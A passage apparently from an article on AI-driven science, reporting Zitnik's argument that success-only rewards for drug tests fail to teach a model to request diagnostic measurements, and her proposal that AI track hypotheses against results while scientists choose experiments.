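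Zitnik adds that each test is only partly informative. If a drug fails to help diseased cells, the hypothesis about the disease may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the drug may not have entered the cells. All three cases earn a reward of zero, though they call for different next experiments. Measuring how much of the drug reached its target would distinguish some of them, but it would not make the treatment more successful. Training that rewards only successful treatments therefore does little to teach the model to request that measurement.

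Zitnik proposes that AI continually check hypotheses against new results and keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis it tested, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. This gives the model less independence than Cubuk and Fedus have in mind. The record could also supply training data that published papers usually lack, including failed experiments and the reasons for running them.
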